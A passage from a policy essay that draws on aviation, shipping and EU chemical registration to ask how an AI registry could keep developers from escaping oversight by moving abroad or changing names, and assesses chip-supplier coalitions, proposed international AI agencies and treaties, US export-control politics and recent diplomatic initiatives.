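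These totals do not show how many banned ships went to work in other regions. Each ship has a permanent number and the Paris MoU publishes its inspection results in bulk, so a researcher could look for banned ships in the records of the other regional inspection agreements. Owners have a clear incentive to move banned ships. For example, a hypothetical ship earns $10,000 a day and could earn 80 per cent of that outside the region. A three-month ban would cost its owner about $180,000 if the ship moved, and $900,000 if it had nowhere else to go.

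The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships avoid inspection by passing along its members' coasts without calling at their ports. An AI company that had withdrawn from a country's market would be in much the same position. The Paris MoU also reports a rise in fraudulent certificates and in false flags, where a ship claims a registration it does not have.

### Registering chemicals

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals law, works by restricting which products can be sold in the EU. Under a rule headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year unless it has registered the substance with the European Chemicals Agency and supplied data on its properties and hazards.

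A manufacturer outside the EU cannot register a substance itself. Either each of its importers registers the substance, or the manufacturer appoints an "only representative" based in the EU, who registers it once and takes over the importers' duties. The AI Act's authorised representative has a similar role, but the chemicals rules put more commercial pressure on manufacturers, because importers cannot lawfully bring in the product without a valid registration.

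The end of the Brexit transition period in December 2020 tested the rule on companies that had not moved. Registrations held by companies in Great Britain lapsed unless the companies had transferred them to a business or representative in the EU. British chemical makers could keep their European customers only if the registrations were held by someone EU authorities could reach.

REACH is weaker at ensuring good data. When a company submits a file, the agency checks that it is complete but does not judge the quality of its studies. Quality is covered by a separate compliance check, which originally had to include at least 5 per cent of the files in each tonnage band. The EU raised that minimum to 20 per cent in 2020. If the agency finds a gap, it orders the company to supply the missing information by a deadline. Under the law as adopted, national authorities were responsible for penalties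 for ignoring such an order, and a failed check did not automatically cancel the registration. A company could therefore keep selling a substance for years while it argued with officials over the tests.

This matters for an AI registry because a developer's file would also contain test results that take time and expertise to assess. If officials checked only that every box was filled in, a careless developer could gain good standing as quickly as a careful one. Officials could instead make standing provisional until someone had reviewed the file. That would be practical with a few frontier developers, though it was hardly possible with tens of thousands of chemical files.

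The tonnage threshold applies to each legal entity. As written, the rule would let a group that imports 5 tonnes a year escape registration by splitting the imports among six affiliates, each below one tonne. New York's RAISE Act avoids this weakness by adding up affiliates' revenues.

### How the three treat a new name

| | Airlines | Ships | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose record counts | The airline and its home authority | The ship, its flag, its certifier and the company that runs it | The data for one substance, filed by one legal entity |
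| What Europe withholds | Airports and airspace | Ports and anchorages | The right to make, import or sell the substance |
| After a move abroad | The new country may already be under a ban; a certificate from the wrong country counts against the airline | The risk score may change, but a ban stays in force | An importer or a representative in the EU must hold the registration |
| After a change of company | A country-wide ban still applies; otherwise the new airline needs its own certificate and authorisation | A ban stays with the ship, but the company's rating may not | The new company must register or take over a registration; its owners' past conduct does not bar it |

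The port system lets a ship enter until it has failed several times. That suits a trade with thousands of ships, where each ship can do limited harm and inspectors can recognise its hull. An AI developer can train a dangerous model in a single run, so a registry that waited for a third offence could act much too late.

EASA's authorisation is a better model for new AI developers, because an airline has to satisfy the agency before its first flight. A developer that reappeared under another name would have to apply again, and officials could examine its owners, staff and computing before it bought any chips. Officials would still need permanent identification numbers to connect the new application with the old offence.

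Country-wide bans would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Most of the countries on the Air Safety List have small airlines that few Europeans depend on. The EU can ban every Tanzanian airline without disrupting much European travel, but if it banned every American AI developer because it judged American oversight inadequate, European companies would lose many of the models they use.

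## How many countries would have to take part?

A company that wants to escape oversight needs a host country with land, electricity and advanced chips. Many countries have land and electricity, but the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in only five places: the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five refused to supply countries without proper oversight, a country with lax rules would have little to offer the company. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge sets out such a plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

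### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield's plan works in three steps:

1. Each country regulates its own developers. They would notify the government before a frontier training run, and might later need its approval. Data centres would file usage reports and accept audits. A company that refused could not buy large numbers of advanced chips.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets common standards and checks that members meet them. It also helps members share the benefits of AI.
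3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that comply with the agency's standards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) puts a similar condition on exports of nuclear material.

A developer that moved to a country outside the agreement could not get new chips from any member country, even under another name or through a subsidiary. The country it moved to could regain its supply by improving its oversight.

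To enforce the agreement, members would keep a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would later add random audits and a record of who held each chip, so that the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Eventually the chips might verify their location or require permission to keep working.

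Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on model inspection rules until the early 1970s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this plan and similar ones depend on technology that is not ready, such as chips that can reliably meter their own use. The early stages, though, need little more than sales records and auditors.

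### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had put the common standards into law and could enforce them. The idea comes partly from aviation and shipping, and partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

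National regulators would license developers, large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not serve an unlicensed developer, so the rule would cover renting computing power as well as buying chips.

Members could refuse to export chips to an uncertified country and to import products made with its AI. The import ban would give some leverage to countries that have large markets but make no chips. It would be hard to enforce, though, because a car designed with an unlicensed model looks like any other car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would probably work best against AI services sold openly under the developer's own name.

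Members might also have to write these trade limits into their own laws to be certified. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certification. Governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas on the Pacific fishing register a single member can veto the withdrawal of a vessel's good standing. The drawback is that one important departure could lead to others. If a few key markets left, the remaining members might weaken or abandon the rules.

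### A treaty with a register of clusters

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, because they think such AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of New York's threshold.

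Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and could not move chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

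Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10^22 FLOP in around a week. At that rate, an unregistered cluster would need almost two years to reach the banned size. But the registration limit is about a forty-seventh of the new US threshold for rented computing, which is so low that the register would include many businesses with no interest in frontier AI.

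Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that the US and China would run through a council in which each had a veto. If the US paused alone, they say, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want almost every country to join, and would deny chips to those that did not. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and suggest starting with measures to build trust and transparency.

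| | Secure Chips Agreement | Country certification | Superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Oversight of frontier training | Common minimum safety standards | A halt to more capable general AI |
| What outsiders lose | Advanced chips | Chips, and markets for products made with their AI | Chips and chipmaking equipment; possible sanctions or stronger action |
| Members needed at the start | The five chip suppliers | A core group with large markets | The US and China |

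### Why five suppliers might be enough

The case for a small coalition is strong because the five supplier countries depend on one another. TSMC makes chips in Taiwan to American designs, using Dutch machines and other products from Japan and South Korea. If one of the five broke the agreement, it could not keep a host country with lax rules supplied for long without help from the others. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas every nuclear-related product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

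A host could stockpile chips before the coalition cut it off, but they would soon be out of date. Belfield cites a projection that frontier training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, released in 2023, and 2030, or nearly fourfold a year. At that rate, a host that started with just enough computing power for a frontier run would after one year have about a quarter of what it needed, and after two years about a fourteenth. A company that wanted to compete with the leading developers would have good reason not to move there.

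A company willing to stay behind the frontier could do better. According to Scher and colleagues, improved algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a developer could match the earlier 29,000-chip training run with about 3,200 chips after two years and 1,100 after three. The coalition could keep a rogue developer from leading, but the developer's models would still become more capable. Members would have to keep lowering their thresholds and find a way to control chips already abroad.

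Taiwan's disputed status is a practical problem, since China would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the US and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could cover chips.

### China's own chips

The five suppliers would lose control of the chip supply if China made enough good chips to export. In 2025 Beijing reportedly barred Chinese companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, to get them to buy domestic ones. That September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Chinese chipmakers were "nanoseconds behind us", according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Huang was arguing for permission to sell in China, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Belfield (2024) thought a fully Chinese supply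 chain was years if not decades away.

Licence applications suggest that Chinese companies still wanted foreign chips well after Huang's remark. Between December 2025 and May 2026, suppliers asked the US government for permission to sell them 3.4 million chips.

But Chinese chips could weaken the coalition even if they were worse than Nvidia's. If they were a third as fast, the 100-day run would need about 87,000 of them. That would take more electricity and cabling, but a rich host could afford it. China's spare supply matters more than the quality of its chips. Chinese developers will probably take most of the supply while they are short of computing power. Once they have enough, Chinese manufacturers could sell to countries that the coalition had excluded, and the coalition would need China as a sixth member.

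Belfield considers an agency without China more likely, because China objects to US export controls and Americans fear espionage. Such an agency may be the only kind that could start soon, but Scher and colleagues are probably right that it could not work indefinitely unless China joined.

An embargo also encourages smuggling and the search for substitutes. Belfield replies that existing export controls already do this, and that most assessments found little smuggling. Later evidence undercuts the claim about smuggling. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. If all of that was spent on AI servers at $40,000 a chip, it would cover about 62,000 chips, twice the number needed for the 100-day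 run. A wider embargo would also give Chinese chipmakers more potential customers.

### Hosts that gain from lax rules

Belfield uses the term "compute haven", by analogy with "tax haven", for a country that attracts developers by leaving them alone. Such a country could earn money from data centres while the rest of the world shared the risks. South-East Asia's data centres for Chinese customers show how quickly such a business can grow where the rules allow it.

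A haven needs a continuing supply of chips, and the five suppliers have little reason to sell them to a country that undercuts their own rules. This should deter a government that expects the suppliers to keep refusing, but one that expects them to give in might build the data centres anyway and negotiate later.

Most possible hosts also lack the kind of law that the agency would certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The agency would have to accept very different laws or exclude many countries that do not want to become havens. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization they propose could monitor companies directly for governments that cannot afford their own regulator. Those governments would still have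 to impose the penalties.

### Would members keep withholding chips?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it is difficult to design shared export controls that would survive if a member later decided to break the agreement. The US record suggests that a member could also weaken the controls gradually while remaining in the coalition.

In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but by July it had told Nvidia it would grant one. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for licences, according to ITnews' *Nvidia и AMD будут платить Вашингтону 15% от выручки в Китае*. Around the same time, China eased its controls on rare earth metals and the US lifted restrictions on chip-design software. In December President Trump announced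 an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, which was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule resulted from the same trade negotiations.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number requested, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had permission to send 75,000 chips each to Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Each allocation was more than twice what the 100-day run would need and about a hundred times the November rule's threshold for rented computing.

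Far fewer chips may have reached China than the US approved. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia has since reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from licensed sales to China and said it has stopped shipping H200s there, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But for a coalition, the approvals matter more than the deliveries because they show what the US government was willing to allow.

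Earlier US administrations also made large exceptions. VnExpress reported that between November 2020 and April 2021, at the end of Trump's first term and the start of Biden's, suppliers received licences to sell $61 billion of goods to Huawei and almost $42 billion to the chipmaker SMIC. Companies often leave part of a licence unused, so these figures overstate what they sold.

In July 2026 the US still barred Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips from China, according to Forkast. Congress may also tighten control over licences. In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, as Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported. Forkast reports that the version in the Senate's draft defence bill would give Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. But the president could veto the resolution, so Congress would normally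 need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wanted.

Other suppliers also have interests in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, have important factories there and need American permission to equip them. The US granted that permission for 2026, according to Reuters' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). South Korea would therefore risk Chinese retaliation if it joined an embargo and American pressure if it didn't.

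An agreement could make members more reliable by letting the agency decide which countries qualify and requiring members to refuse exports to the rest. Governments would probably resist such a clause, because they could no longer trade chips for rare earths or a share of the revenue.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Recent diplomacy has produced nothing close to a chip agreement. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The full list of signatories in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) does not include the US, China, Google or Meta. Of the five chip suppliers, only the Netherlands signed.

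The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to share information and early warnings, but they set no common limits on models or training runs. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties but mentioned a public directory of non-sensitive test results. Such a directory could be the start of a shared register if governments later made entries compulsory. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

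Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for leaders of the G20 group of large economies to agree at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of them makes access to chips depend on compliance.

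The G20 includes most of the necessary countries. The US, China, Japan and South Korea belong to it, and the Netherlands is represented through the EU, but Taiwan is absent. The group usually works through voluntary commitments, and *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes its 2019 AI principles as non-binding. Trump has also dismissed the idea of international guardrails, writing in September that AI needs only a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

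The other members could adopt a compact without the US, as they did with the declaration at the 2025 summit, which the US boycotted. Such a compact might still be useful, because an agency cannot certify countries until governments agree on a standard. But the other members could not run a chip embargo without the US, whose companies design most of the chips.

### Objections of principle

Even an effective coalition might be undesirable. A body that decides who may use large amounts of computing power could favour its friends, punish rivals or help governments watch researchers. The danger is greatest under the superintelligence treaty, which would give two governments a veto over AI development everywhere. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the present course is worse because it may leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten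 people. That reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. A registry with more modest aims would be safer if its agency had limited powers, published its decisions and allowed appeals. Trager and colleagues would also put representatives of civil society and of countries without frontier developers on their organization's board.

Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets too. Under the superintelligence treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each training run above 10^22 FLOP in person, and the treaty's technical staff would have supervised access to the code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they had learned. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, which would act as a "firewall" between the company and the international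 body. They concede this is only a partial solution, because the people who set the standards need to know about recent advances. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the compute threshold would need to fall, but explaining why could reveal the discovery to competitors.

The hardest objection is about fairness. Countries that make chips would set conditions for countries that don't, much as the NPT lets a few states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Belfield expects this criticism and thinks large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits. The complaint is already common in AI diplomacy. At the 2025 G20 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that technology was becoming concentrated in a few hands (Mohan 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*).

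Belfield answers that the agency would share the benefits of AI, and that any country could qualify for chips by improving its oversight. This would be fairer than an export ban based on nationality, but only if the suppliers had to meet the same conditions. The US would probably fail them now, because no federal law requires developers to report large training runs. Other governments would have good reason to reject inspections and reporting duties that the largest AI power had not imposed on its own companies.
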